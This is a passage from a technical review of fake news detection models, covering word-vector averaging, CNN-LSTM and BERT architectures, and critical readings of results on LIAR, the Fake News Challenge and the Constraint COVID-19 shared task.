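The easiest way to use word vectors is to average them over the article and feed the average to an ordinary classifier. Vijayaraghavan, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Fake News Detection with Different Models*, tried this on about 20,800 articles with the same fields and labels as the Kaggle Fake News set. They used word2vec, an older method that learns vectors by predicting words from their neighbours, and compared it with raw counts and TF-IDF using three-fold cross-validation. Logistic regression scored 94.8% with TF-IDF and 91.3% with averaged vectors, and a linear SVM scored 94.6% and 91.2%. Only the random forest did better with the vectors, by one percentage point.

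Like a bag of words, an average loses word order. A telling word such as "infowars" also has little effect on an average of several hundred words. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues suggest that the results may also have been poor because they trained their vectors on the news articles themselves rather than on a much larger collection.

The choice between GloVe and word2vec seems to matter less than how the classifier uses the vectors. *Self Multi-Head Attention-based Convolutional Neural Networks for fake news detection* reports 95.9% for a network with word2vec and 94.7% for the same network with GloVe.

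### From 300 words to one probability

A CNN-LSTM keeps the word vectors separate and in order. In this example, the input is a 300-word article with 100-dimensional GloVe vectors, and the network has 128 filters of width 3, max pooling of size 2, an LSTM with 100 units and a sigmoid output. The table shows the array size after each step and the number of parameters the network learns.

| Step | Array after the step | Numbers to learn |
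|---|---|---|
| Look up the word vectors | 300 × 100 | None, if the vectors stay fixed |
| Apply 128 filters of width 3 | 298 × 128 | 38,528 |
| Max pooling, size 2 | 149 × 128 | None |
| LSTM with 100 units | 100 | 91,600 |
| Sigmoid output | 1 | 101 |

The array needs a fixed length, so researchers usually truncate longer articles and pad shorter ones with zeros. Articles in Fake or Real News average about 765 words, so a 300-word limit would discard more than half of a typical one.

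**The convolutional layer** looks at three consecutive words at a time. A filter consists of 300 weights, one for each of the 100 numbers in each of the three word vectors, plus a constant. At position t its output is:

a_t = max(0, w · [x_t, x_(t+1), x_(t+2)] + b)

x_t is the vector of the word at position t, and the square brackets join the three vectors into one list of 300 numbers. The filter starts at words 1 to 3 and moves one word at a time to words 298 to 300, which gives 298 outputs. The other 127 filters do the same with different weights, so each position has 128 numbers instead of 100.

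A filter works like a trigram that also matches similar words. In Ahmed's experiments, long phrases did badly mainly because exact phrases rarely repeat. But a filter that has a high output for "officials confirmed yesterday" will also have a fairly high output for "spokesman confirmed today", because the words have similar vectors. The filter can therefore learn from many related phrases that each occur only once or twice.

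**Max pooling** takes the outputs in pairs (positions 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, and so on) and keeps the higher of the two for each filter. This halves the number of positions to 149, and the main benefit is that the LSTM has half as many steps to process. The pooled output still shows that a phrase occurred and roughly where, but not which of the two positions it was in.

**The LSTM** goes through the 149 positions in order. It carries two lists of 100 numbers from step to step: a memory c and an output h. If v_t is the list of 128 pooled numbers at step t, σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, the LSTM computes:

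- forget gate: f_t = σ(W_f [h_(t−1), v_t] + b_f)
- input gate: i_t = σ(W_i [h_(t−1), v_t] + b_i)
- output gate: o_t = σ(W_o [h_(t−1), v_t] + b_o)
- candidate values: g_t = tanh(W_g [h_(t−1), v_t] + b_g)
- new memory: c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t−1) + i_t ⊙ g_t
- new output: h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

The forget gate sets how much of each number in the old memory is kept, the input gate sets how much of the new candidate is added, and the output gate sets how much of the memory appears in the output. All three gates depend on both the current phrase and what came before. Each of the four W matrices has 100 rows and 228 columns (100 for the previous output and 128 for the new input). Each matrix and its 100 constants make 22,900 numbers, for a total of 91,600.

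The gates are meant to keep information for a long time. If the forget gate for one entry stays at 0.99, about 22% of a value stored at the start remains after 149 steps, compared with practically nothing at 0.9. Training can push the gate towards 1 for information that is useful later, such as whether the opening attributed the story to a named source. Simpler recurrent networks have no such control, and in practice they have trouble learning connections across more than a few dozen words.

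**The sigmoid output** turns the last hidden state, h, into a probability with the logistic regression formula. Its inputs are 100 features the network has learned rather than precomputed word weights.

A BiLSTM adds a second LSTM that runs from the end of the text to the beginning, and joins the two final outputs into a list of 200 numbers. This lets the network interpret a phrase using the text both before and after it.

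A CNN without an LSTM usually takes the highest output of each filter over the whole text, so the article becomes 128 numbers that represent which kinds of phrases it contains but not their order. A plain LSTM skips the filters and processes the 300 word vectors directly. The usual argument for combining the two, quoted in *Transforming Fake News* (Blackledge and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2021), is that the convolutional part extracts local features and the LSTM learns long-term dependencies.

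Training starts from random numbers and repeatedly adjusts all 130,229 of them in the direction that makes the training labels more probable. With only a few thousand articles, a network this large can easily overfit, fitting chance patterns in the training set that don't hold elsewhere. The usual precautions are to stop training early and use dropout, which sets a random share of the values inside the network to zero at each training step so that the network can't depend on any one of them.

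### LIAR: a small lead for the CNN

In 2017, Wang published the LIAR dataset along with one of the first neural network results on fake news. The networks assigned each statement to one of PolitiFact's six grades using only its text. They used 300-dimensional word2vec vectors, and the CNN had 128 filters each for spans of 2, 3 and 4 words. It kept only the highest output of each filter, which gave 384 numbers per statement.

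The table shows the test accuracies, with approximate numbers of correct statements worked out from them.

| Model | Accuracy | Correct out of 1,283 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common grade | 0.208 | 267 |
| BiLSTM | 0.233 | 299 |
| Logistic regression | 0.247 | 317 |
| SVM | 0.255 | 327 |
| CNN | 0.270 | 346 |

The CNN had the highest accuracy, but it classified only about 19 more statements correctly than the SVM. Wang reports that the difference is significant (p < 0.0001 in a paired t-test), which is hard to reconcile with such a small gap in accuracy.

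Only the statements that exactly one of the two models gets right can separate them. If the CNN alone is right on b statements and the SVM alone on c, then b − c is about 19 and the test statistic is roughly 19 / √(b + c). For p to be below 0.0001, the statistic must be at least about 3.9, so b + c can be at most about 23. The two models would then have to be right together or wrong together on all but about 23 of the 1,283 statements, which is very unlikely for such different models when each is right only about a quarter of the time. If their successes were independent, b + c would be about 497 and p would be about 0.4. With half as many such statements, p would still be above 0.2.

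One possible explanation is that the test compared the predicted grades themselves, not their accuracy. Wang describes it as a comparison of the two models' predictions, and such a t-test could easily be significant if one model tended to predict higher grades than the other, even if neither was more accurate. The models were also close on the validation set, where the CNN scored 0.260 and the SVM 0.258, a difference of about three statements out of 1,284. I'd treat them as roughly tied.

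The BiLSTM got about 28 fewer statements right than the SVM. Wang blames overfitting, which is plausible because about 10,000 short statements are not much training data for a recurrent network. Even the CNN misgraded almost three in four statements, which fits the view that a short claim rarely contains enough information to show whether it is true.

Wang's paper also describes a "hybrid CNN" that combines the text with information about the speaker, such as party and job. Only the speaker information passes through a BiLSTM, so the model is not a CNN-LSTM in the usual sense. Including all of this information raised accuracy from 0.270 to 0.274, or about five more statements classified correctly. Adding only one item, whichever it was, lowered accuracy.

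Later networks did better on LIAR. *IFND*, a paper that introduced a dataset of Indian news, reports 35.1% for a CNN-BiLSTM that used GloVe vectors and attention, a mechanism that learns how much weight to give each part of the text. If this is accuracy on the six-way task, it is a clear improvement, but the network still misclassified about two thirds of the statements.

### Near-perfect scores on articles

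Results on full articles look very different. *FNDNet* (Kaliyar, Goswami and colleagues, 2020) uses GloVe vectors in a deep CNN, which stacks several convolutional layers. The first layer works on the word vectors, and each later layer works on the outputs of the one before it, so the later filters can respond to combinations of phrases. FNDNet's accuracy was 98.36%. *MCred*, a later paper on a BERT and CNN model, lists FNDNet's test data as the Kaggle set.

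A simpler model, logistic regression with TF-IDF, scored 94.8% on the same kind of data in experiments by Vijayaraghavan and colleagues. That is 52 errors per 1,000 articles, compared with 16 for FNDNet. Some of the gap may come from differences in preparation, since they removed all numbers and punctuation and kept only 10,000 words. Still, the gap is much larger than the one between Wang's CNN and SVM, and it is reasonable to think that the deep CNN learned something the simpler model missed, though not necessarily anything about truth.

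The highest score in the same experiments, 94.88%, came from an "LSTM" that used word counts. The name is misleading because word counts describe the whole article at once, which left the LSTM only one step to process. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it essentially an ordinary feed-forward network. They also ran an LSTM over the first 200 words of each article and considered the results solid, but they left it out of the comparison because it took too long to tune.

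In *Fake news detection: A hybrid CNN-RNN based deep learning approach*, Nasir, Khan and Varlamis (2021) tested a CNN-LSTM on two datasets with very different labels. The model was about 99% accurate on ISOT and about 60% accurate on FA-KES, a collection of reports about the Syrian war.

Always answering "true" on FA-KES would give 53% accuracy. A fifth of the dataset is only 161 articles, so a seven-point lead on a test set of that size would amount to about 11 articles and could be partly luck. One obvious reason for the drop is size, since FA-KES has 804 articles and ISOT has almost 45,000. The other is that recognising the style of Reuters is enough on ISOT, while the FA-KES labels depend on casualty records, and a network can't learn from the wording whether an air strike killed 12 people or 20.

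The experiment can't separate these two explanations. Training the same network on 800 articles from ISOT would help, because a score far above 60% would mean that the size of FA-KES isn't the main problem.

Nasir and colleagues also trained the hybrid on one dataset and tested it on another. Blackledge and Atapour-Abarghouei report that the hybrid generalised poorly and that the results indicated overfitting. *IFND* reports 50% accuracy for what appears to be the same hybrid, which is about what guessing would achieve.

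### The Fake News Challenge is about agreement

Some CNN-LSTM results that look like fake news detection come from a different task, stance detection. The Fake News Challenge, a 2017 competition with 50 teams, used a dataset of headlines paired with article bodies. For each pair, the classifier decides whether the body agrees with the headline, disagrees with it, discusses the same topic without taking a position, or is unrelated.

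*A Retrospective Analysis of the Fake News Challenge Stance Detection Task* (Hanselowski, PVS and colleagues, 2018) uses the headline "Hundreds of Palestinians flee floods in Gaza as Israel opens dams" as an example. One article reports the evacuation and says that the Israeli authorities opened the dams, so it is labelled as agreeing. Another quotes an Israeli denial that the south of the country has any dams, so it is labelled as disagreeing. A third, about an Apple product, is labelled as unrelated. The labels describe how each article relates to the headline, not whether Israel opened any dams. If the headline is false, the article that agrees with it is also false and the article labelled as disagreeing is accurate.

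The organisers meant stance detection to be a first step. If a system could identify which outlets support a claim and which dispute it, a fact-checker could use this to judge the claim. Deciding whether the claim was true was not part of the competition.

In *Fake News Stance Detection Using Deep Learning Architecture (CNN-LSTM)*, Umer, Imtiaz and colleagues (2020) reported 97.8% accuracy on this data with a hybrid network. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to compress the input into fewer numbers before passing it to the network. Their score measures how often the model recognised the relation between two texts, so it isn't comparable with 99% on ISOT or 98% on the Kaggle set.

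The number is also less impressive than it looks, because most of the pairs are easy to classify. According to the Fake News Challenge's description, 73.1% of the 49,972 training pairs are labelled "unrelated", 17.8% "discuss", 7.4% "agree" and 1.7% "disagree". The organisers made the unrelated pairs by randomly matching headlines with articles on other topics, so a model can spot most of them by checking whether the two texts share any words. A program that recognised every unrelated pair and answered "discuss" for the rest would be 90.9% accurate on this data without distinguishing agreement from disagreement.

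Hanselowski and colleagues found the same problem in the competition's official score, which gives a quarter of a point for separating related from unrelated pairs and the rest for identifying the exact stance. The simple program just described would score 0.833, above the winning system's 0.820. The researchers recommended macro F1 instead, on which the program scores 0.444 and the winner 0.582.

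They also asked five people to label 200 of the pairs. Agreement between the raters was good overall (a kappa of 0.69), but it fell to 0.22 without the unrelated pairs. Even the raters' combined answers had a macro F1 of 0.754 against the official labels, with 0.59 for "agree" and 0.67 for "disagree". This makes the model's 97.8% a little suspicious. If the class proportions were about the same, the model was right on at least about 92% of the related pairs, which is far better than people did. One explanation would be an overlap between training and test data. The same article appears in many pairs, so a random split of the pairs puts it in both parts, whereas the official split keeps whole topics apart.

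On the official split, neural networks over word vectors added little. The winning team had combined a deep CNN over word2vec with gradient-boosted trees that used word counts, TF-IDF and other features. On its own, the CNN had a macro F1 of 0.308 and never classified a "discuss" pair correctly, while the trees scored 0.570. The trees alone also had a slightly higher official score than the combination. Hanselowski and colleagues then built a feed-forward network using selected features, which scored 0.607, and a version that added stacked LSTMs, which scored 0.609. The LSTM version did better on the rare "disagree" class, but its score was still very poor (0.180, compared with 0.151).

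### Does the hybrid need both parts?

The usual argument for the CNN-LSTM is that the filters capture local phrases, the LSTM captures their order over long distances, and the combination works better than either alone. Unlike a high score for the hybrid, an ablation tests this at least partly, because it removes one component and measures how much worse the model gets.

Three studies made comparisons of this kind. *Fake News Identification on Twitter with Hybrid CNN and RNN Models* (Ajao, Bhowmik and Zargari, 2018) used about 5,800 tweets on five news events, such as the Charlie Hebdo attack, labelled by whether they were rumours, not by whether they were false. *A Deep Ensemble Framework for Fake News Detection and Classification* (Roy, Basak and colleagues, 2018) used LIAR with its speaker information. *An Optimized Hybrid Deep Learning Model to Detect COVID-19 Misleading Information*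 (Alouffi, Alharbi and colleagues, 2021) used 200-dimensional GloVe vectors on three datasets of COVID-19 news. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Study and data | CNN | LSTM or BiLSTM | Both | Best TF-IDF model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ajao: rumour tweets | – | 82.3 | 80.4 | – |
| Roy: LIAR with speaker data | 42.9 | 42.7 | 44.9 | – |
| Alouffi: COVID dataset 1 | 78.8 | 78.7 | 93.2 | 89.9 |
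| Alouffi: COVID dataset 2 | 97.5 | 96.8 | 97.7 | 96.9 |
| Alouffi: COVID dataset 3 | 71.8 | 70.2 | 77.2 | 76.9 |

Ajao and colleagues found that adding a CNN made the LSTM slightly worse. They suggest that the hybrid had too few training examples. Their abstract presents 82% accuracy as the result of a framework combining the two, but the LSTM alone achieved that score. Adding dropout to the LSTM lowered its accuracy to 73.8%, a much larger drop than adding the CNN caused.

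Roy and colleagues gained two percentage points by combining the networks. On LIAR's standard test set, this would be about 25 statements, more than Wang's CNN gained over the SVM but not much above the sampling error. Their model is an ensemble that uses the CNN and the BiLSTM side by side instead of passing the output of one to the other. Combining two different models often helps a little because they make different mistakes, so the gain isn't good evidence that phrases and long-range order both matter. Most of the difference between these scores and Wang's 27% probably comes from the speaker data and how the model used it.

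The strongest evidence for the hybrid comes from the first COVID dataset, where it beat each of its component networks alone by more than 14 points. But the comparison was unfair. Alouffi and colleagues used an automatic search to choose each network's settings, and allowed the hybrid up to 1,024 filters but the plain CNN only 128. On this dataset, the search chose 768 for the hybrid and about 32 for the CNN. The hybrid also had an extra layer before the output, so it may have won because it was larger.

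The plain networks' scores are also odd. Both were about 11 points below logistic regression with TF-IDF, which suggests a problem with their training. The CNN scored 99.1% in cross-validation but only 78.8% on the test set. A drop of 20 points is very hard to explain if the test set was a random fifth of the same data, and logistic regression lost only three points. If the CNN was badly trained, beating it doesn't show that the LSTM is useful.

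On the other two datasets, the hybrid beat the best TF-IDF model by less than one point. The scores of the weakest classifiers imply that about 95% of the items in the second of these datasets belong to one class, so always predicting that class would score close to the best result.

The texts are too short for these results to show much about long-range order, including whether an LSTM helps by connecting the beginning of an article to the end. Alouffi and colleagues cut every item to 32 words, and with a filter width of 3 and pooling of size 3, the LSTM has only 10 steps to process. Tweets at the time of these five events had at most 140 characters, and statements in LIAR average 18 words.

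Full articles would be a better test, and there the evidence is slightly against recurrent networks. *Fake news detection based on a hybrid BERT and LightGBM models* compares a linear SVM on TF-IDF weights with an LSTM over GloVe vectors on ISOT. On the full text, the SVM was 99.4% accurate and the LSTM 98.5%. On the titles alone, the SVM was 95.2% accurate and the LSTM 97.9%. The LSTM therefore helped on texts of a dozen or so words but not on texts of several hundred, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the argument about long-range order.

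A likely reason is that a full article contains so many clues to its publisher that a model can add them up without using their order. A title has only a few words, so it matters more how they fit together and whether the model can use words that were rare or absent in training. GloVe helps with such words. But the comparison changes both the representation and the classifier, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the gain on titles.

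Differences between studies are often larger than the differences these ablations measure. Kaliyar, Goswami and Narang (2021), in *A Hybrid Model for Effective Fake News Detection*, reported 91.9% for a CNN-LSTM on PHEME, the rumour collection that Ajao and colleagues also used. Ajao's hybrid, a model of the same type, scored 80.4%. The gap is more than 11 points, whereas Ajao's models with and without the CNN differed by two. The two groups may have used different versions of the data, and differences in preparation, settings and data splits could also contribute to the gap.

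A more direct test of the argument would be to shuffle the pooled phrases before they reach the LSTM, in both training and testing. This would remove their order while leaving the network and its size unchanged. If accuracy on full articles hardly changed, the LSTM would be relying on which phrases appear and how often, rather than on their order.

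## Fine-tuning BERT for fake news, 2019 to 2021

A network that uses GloVe vectors starts with some information about individual words, but it has to learn from the labelled articles how words combine. BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) starts with some information about both. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT, a large network, on unlabelled books and Wikipedia articles, then adapted it to a range of language tasks by adding a single layer, in some cases with only a few thousand labelled examples. In a 2021 competition on COVID-19 posts, the best BERT-based system made about 80% fewer errors than a linear model with TF-IDF. Some of that lead seems to come from links and emoji, which the organisers had removed from the linear model's input.

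### From words to tokens

BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, called tokens. Common words have their own token, and BERT splits rarer words into pieces. For example, "flightless" becomes "flight" and "less", with a mark on the second piece to show that it continues a word. BERT can therefore represent any English word, whereas GloVe has no vector for a word outside its list. The pieces of a new word may not reveal much about its meaning, though. "COVID" didn't exist in 2018, so the original BERT has to assemble it from pieces.

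Each token has a learned vector of 768 numbers in the base version of BERT. BERT adds a second vector for the token's position and a third that shows whether the token belongs to the first or second text, since some tasks involve pairs of texts. It also puts a special classification token, CLS, at the start of every input.

### How self-attention works

BERT is a transformer, a type of network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation. Its main operation is self-attention, which gives each token a new vector by averaging information from all the tokens in the text. Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how much of the other token's value goes into the average:

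Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d_k is the number of entries in each key. The softmax function replaces each score x with e^x and divides by the total, so the weights add up to 1. Dividing by √d_k stops the scores from growing with the number of entries in the vectors. Without it, nearly all the weight could go to one token, which would slow training.

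Self-attention can separate the two meanings of "bank" that share one GloVe vector. Suppose each word's vector has just two numbers, the first for water and the second for money. "River" is (2, 0), "loan" is (0, 2), "bank" is (1, 1) and "the" is (0, 0). To keep the arithmetic short, let each word's query, key and value equal its vector. The table shows the attention weights for "bank" in the phrase "the river bank".

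| Word | Value | Dot product with "bank" | Divided by √2 | Weight after softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.108 |
| river | (2, 0) | 2 | 1.414 | 0.446 |
| bank | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.414 | 0.446 |

The new vector for "bank" is 0.446 × (2, 0) + 0.446 × (1, 1), which is (1.34, 0.45). In "the bank loan", the same calculation gives (0.45, 1.34). "Bank" starts with the same vector in both phrases, but its new vector is mostly about water in the first and mostly about money in the second. The 768 numbers in a real BERT vector don't have such simple meanings.

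Each layer of BERT-base runs 12 of these calculations, called heads, in parallel, with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers each. One head could link a verb to its subject while another links a pronoun to a name. The layer joins the results and passes each token's vector through a small feed-forward network. BERT-base has 12 layers, so the later ones combine vectors that already contain information about the context.

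Each layer has about 7.1 million parameters, with 2.4 million for attention and 4.7 million for the feed-forward network. The 12 layers together have 85 million, and the token vectors add 23 million. A few smaller parts bring the total to the roughly 110 million that Devlin and colleagues report, about 840 times as many as in the CNN-LSTM example above. BERT-large has 24 layers and 340 million parameters.

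A weighted average doesn't depend on the order of its inputs. Without the position vectors, BERT, like a bag of words, could not tell "Senator sues newspaper" from "Newspaper sues senator". BERT can also connect the first and last words of a text in a single step, whereas an LSTM has to carry the information through every step in between. Vaswani and colleagues argue that these shorter paths make long-range connections easier to learn.

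### Pre-training on hidden words and sentence pairs

Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on two tasks that need no human labels. In the first, they selected 15% of the tokens at random and had the network predict them from the rest of the text. To fill the gap in "The senator ___ the bill on Monday", the network has to predict a verb for something senators do to bills.

BERT's developers replaced 80% of the selected tokens with a mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. The mask symbol never appears in later tasks, so a network that had only learned to respond to it might not transfer well. Because any token could be a random replacement, the network also had to keep a useful vector for every token, not only the masked ones.

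Training BERT to fill gaps in text shares a weakness with GloVe. "Confirmed" and "denied" both fit the gap in "Officials ___ the report", so the network learns little from that sentence about how they differ. A longer passage often shows which word is right, and BERT, unlike GloVe, can use that context.

In the second task, the network received two passages and predicted whether the second followed the first, which it did half the time. This task trained the network to compare texts, but seems to matter little for classifying a single text. When Devlin and colleagues removed it, accuracy fell from 88.4% to 84.9% at judging whether a sentence answers a question, but only from 92.7% to 92.6% at judging whether a film review is positive.

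BERT's training text contained about 3.3 billion words, and the network went through it about 40 times. None of the text was labeled as true or false. BERT may have learned some facts from Wikipedia, but it has no information about events after its training.

### Fine-tuning, step by step

To turn BERT into a fake news classifier, researchers feed it a labelled text and take the final vector of the CLS token. Self-attention has mixed information from the whole text into this vector. A linear layer then converts the vector's 768 numbers into two scores, one for fake and one for real. This layer has just 1,538 parameters, the only ones in the model that start from random values.

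Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the scores are 1.2 for fake and −0.3 for real, the probability of fake is 82%. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so it is 0.20 if the text is fake and 1.70 if it is real. Confident mistakes thus produce a much larger loss than correct predictions. Training adjusts all 110 million parameters, not only those in the new layer, to reduce the loss.

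Fine-tuning must adjust BERT's weights in small steps, because large ones could erase what the network learned in pre-training. Devlin and colleagues recommend learning rates, which scale the size of each step, between 0.00002 and 0.00005, with two to four passes over the data. In *g2tmn at Constraint@AAAI2021*, Glazkova, Glazkov and Trifonov (2020) used a rate of 0.00002 and three passes over 6,420 posts, in batches of eight. That is about 2,400 steps, compared with a million in BERT's pre-training.

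Fine-tuning can give different results from run to run because the new layer's starting values and the order of the training examples are random. Devlin and colleagues found that BERT-large sometimes trained badly on small datasets, so they fine-tuned it several times and kept the version that did best on validation data. A difference of a few tenths of a point between two models, each trained once, is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

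Leaving BERT unchanged and using its vectors as fixed inputs to another classifier takes less compute than fine-tuning, but it has worked less well on fake news. Dar and Hashmy report 84.3% accuracy for an SVM with TF-IDF and 81.7% for one with BERT vectors in *A Survey on COVID-19 related Fake News Detection using Machine Learning Models*. Akhtar, Masood and colleagues (2022) also got their best results from conventional classifiers with TF-IDF in *Machine Learning-based Automatic Annotation and Detection of COVID-19 Fake News*. BERT's CLS vector was trained only to judge whether one passage follows another, and Devlin and colleagues warn that it isn't a meaningful summary of a text before fine-tuning.

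### Long articles and the 512-token limit

BERT has position vectors for only 512 tokens, including two special markers when the input is a single text. If each word takes 1.3 tokens on average, a typical article in Fake or Real News has nearly 1,000 tokens, so BERT can process only about the first half of it.

Researchers usually cut off the part of an article that exceeds BERT's input limit. News reports tend to put the main facts first, so the opening is probably the best part to keep. But if an article starts with accurate background and makes its false claim in the tenth paragraph, the classifier never receives the claim. Truncation also keeps clues at the top of an article, such as the agency name that opens some of the Reuters stories in ISOT, and removes those at the bottom, such as an invitation to follow the site on Facebook. Researchers can instead keep some text from both ends,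 or split the article into sections and combine the predictions.

Raising BERT's 512-token limit requires much more computation because self-attention compares every token with every other. Each head computes about 262,000 weights for 512 tokens and just over a million for 1,024. The limit doesn't matter for most social media posts, and Glazkova and colleagues used a maximum of 128 tokens.

### Four variants

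Later models keep most of BERT's design:

- RoBERTa, from Facebook, drops the sentence-pair task, hides different words on each pass through the data and trains on larger batches.
- DistilBERT has half as many layers and learns to imitate the outputs of the full BERT.
- ELECTRA learns to detect which words in a text a smaller network has replaced with plausible alternatives, so it gets a training signal from every token instead of 15% of them.
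- DeBERTa keeps separate vectors for a word's content and its position, and uses both to compute attention.

Many researchers have also added convolutional or recurrent layers on top of these models.

### The first uses: headlines and bodies

Fake news researchers were slow to adopt BERT. Khan and colleagues noted that very few studies had tried it or similar pre-trained models, despite the models' success on other language tasks. One of the first attempts was exBAKE, a 2019 model for stance detection on the Fake News Challenge data.

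BERT suits this task because it can process the headline and body together, using self-attention to compare each word of the headline directly with the words of the body. If the headline mentions dams and a sentence in the body denies there are any, BERT can relate the mention to the denial. Separate lists of word weights for the headline and body show only that both mention dams.

The exBAKE model differs from standard BERT in two ways. First, it is trained with a weighted loss, which penalizes mistakes on rare classes more heavily. Without the weighting, a model can get a low average loss while ignoring "disagree" pairs, because they are so rare. BERT with the weighted loss alone reached a macro F1 of 0.734, compared with 0.609 for the earlier LSTM-based model. Second, exBAKE gets further pre-training on about 287,000 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail before fine-tuning, which raised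 macro F1 to 0.746.

exBAKE's final score, about 0.746, is close to the 0.754 that Hanselowski and colleagues measured for the combined answers of their human raters. Most of the improvement came from BERT and the weighted loss rather than the extra news articles. But the developers described exBAKE as a tool to help readers tell fake news from real news, which goes well beyond stance detection.

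### The Constraint shared task

Constraint was a workshop at the 2021 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Its organisers ran a competition to classify English social media posts about COVID-19 as fake or real, which directly compared many systems on the same test set.

*Fighting an Infodemic* (Patwa, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset of 5,600 real and 5,100 fake posts, split into 6,420 for training, 2,140 for validation and 2,140 for testing. The fake posts are claims that fact-checkers or the researchers had found to be false. The real posts are tweets from 14 verified accounts, such as those of the World Health Organization and the Indian Council of Medical Research. Someone read each of these tweets, but only to confirm that it contained useful information about COVID-19, so the "real" label depends mainly on the source, whereas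 the "fake" label depends on a check of the claim itself.

This gives a classifier several clues that have little to do with truth. Real posts average 32 words and fake ones 22. The most frequent words in the real posts include "cases", "tests", "total" and "confirmed", while those in the fake posts include "trump", "says" and "video". Some of the fake posts also use the fact-checkers' words instead of the hoaxer's. One reads "Scene from TV series viral as dead doctors in Italy due to COVID-19", which accurately describes a hoax but is labelled fake.

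As a baseline, Patwa and colleagues trained four conventional classifiers with TF-IDF. The linear SVM did best, with a weighted F1 of 93.32% on the test set, followed by logistic regression with 91.96%. Weighted F1 averages the two classes in proportion to their size, and on data this balanced it is almost the same as macro F1 or accuracy. (A table in the organisers' later overview gives the baseline as 93.42%, but its text and the original paper both have 93.32%.)

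Patwa, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2021) report in *Overview of CONSTRAINT 2021 Shared Tasks* that 166 teams took part and that the most successful models were BERT or its variants. Glazkova and colleagues won with a weighted F1 of 98.69%. They took a majority vote among three fine-tuned copies of COVID-Twitter-BERT (CT-BERT), a version of BERT-large with extra pre-training on tweets about the pandemic. Their system misclassified 28 of the 2,140 test posts, compared with 143 for the SVM.

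The ranking near the top means much less, because chance alone could move a score by about five errors, and each team could submit five sets of predictions and count the best. Converted to errors, the scores of the top 15 systems range from 28 to 37, with second place at 29 and third at 30. The third-placed system, described in *Exploring Text-transformers in AAAI 2021 Shared Task* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2021), combined several models, including BERT, RoBERTa and ERNIE.

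The five submissions by Glazkova and colleagues would have ranked from 1st to 25th, though each was a vote among three CT-BERT models. The winner differed mainly in that its models were also trained on the validation posts, which gave them a third more data.

At the other end of the ranking, 52 of the 166 teams failed to beat the SVM.

### How much of the lead came from the links?

Before training the SVM, the organisers removed links and all characters other than letters and numbers, including emoji. The winning team kept this information, and their tests on the validation set suggest that it mattered. The error counts in the table are estimates from the F1 scores for the fake class, assuming each model flagged about as many posts as were fake.

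| Model | Treatment of the text | F1, fake class (%) | Errors out of 2,140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, word counts | Punctuation and symbols removed | 88.39 | 237 |
| BERT-base | Lower case | 96.75 | 66 |
| RoBERTa-large | Lower case | 97.62 | 49 |
| RoBERTa-large | Links and emoji removed | 95.68 | 88 |
| CT-BERT | Lower case | 98.07 | 39 |
| CT-BERT | Links replaced by a placeholder, emoji by words | 98.42 | 32 |

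RoBERTa made nearly twice as many errors without links and emoji. Removing hashtags as well made no further difference. CT-BERT did just as well when a placeholder replaced every link, so the presence of a link seems to be the useful clue, rather than its destination. Twitter's link shortening already hides the destination behind what look like random characters.

The SVM in this table used plain word counts and did much worse than the organisers' TF-IDF version, which made 140 errors on the same posts. With links and emoji in its input, RoBERTa made 91 fewer errors than the TF-IDF SVM, and without them it made 52 fewer. About two fifths of RoBERTa's advantage may therefore come from links and emoji, which the SVM never received. This estimate is rough because it relies on single training runs, but adding a placeholder for links to the TF-IDF vocabulary would have been an easy way to check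 it.

The winning team also kept the names of accounts that a post mentions, because posts that mentioned a major news channel such as CNN tended to be real. This helps on the test set, but anyone can mention CNN in a false post.

Glazkova and colleagues found that their system often labeled false reports about infection numbers as real and true posts about vaccines or politics as fake. For example, it accepted a false claim that Northern Ireland was testing at ten times Scotland's rate and rejected a real post that questioned Russia's vaccine. These errors match the word lists above. The real training posts are full of statistics, and the model seems to have learned that posts with statistics are usually real.

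### What pre-training on tweets added

The original BERT was trained on books and encyclopedia articles written before the pandemic, which contained nothing about COVID-19 and little that resembled the hashtags and abbreviated style of tweets. Müller, Salathé and Kummervold (2020), in *COVID-Twitter-BERT*, tried to fix this by continuing the pre-training of BERT-large on pandemic tweets. They collected 160 million tweets from January to April 2020 and removed retweets and near-duplicates, which left 22.5 million tweets with 0.6 billion words. They used the same tasks as BERT's original pre-training, which need no labels.

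They then fine-tuned both models on five classification datasets, none of them about fake news. CT-BERT raised the average F1 from 0.802 to 0.833. They report a 10–30% improvement, meaning the share of the gap to a perfect score that CT-BERT closed. For example, F1 for separating news from personal stories in COVID-19 tweets rose from 0.931 to 0.949, which closes 26% of the gap.

This was the largest relative gain, but the evaluation tweets came from the collection that Müller and colleagues had used for pre-training, so CT-BERT may have already processed them, though without their labels. The relative gain on older tweets about vaccination was almost as large (0.824 to 0.869), and this comparison doesn't have the same problem. On film reviews, which are unrelated to Twitter or the pandemic, F1 rose by only 0.007.

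The competition gives some evidence that CT-BERT's pretraining helps it detect fake news. In the table above, CT-BERT made only about 10 fewer errors than RoBERTa-large, which is closer to it in size. It made about 27 fewer than BERT-base with the same text preprocessing, but that comparison is misleading because CT-BERT has three times as many parameters.

In *Evaluating Deep Learning Approaches for Covid19 Fake News Detection*, Wani, Joshi and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT-base on the competition data with and without further pre-training on COVID-19 tweets. Test accuracy was 98.41% with the extra pre-training and 98.08% without it, a difference of seven posts. CT-BERT, a larger model, scored 98.36%, so BERT-base did as well as the larger model when it was also pre-trained on COVID-19 tweets.

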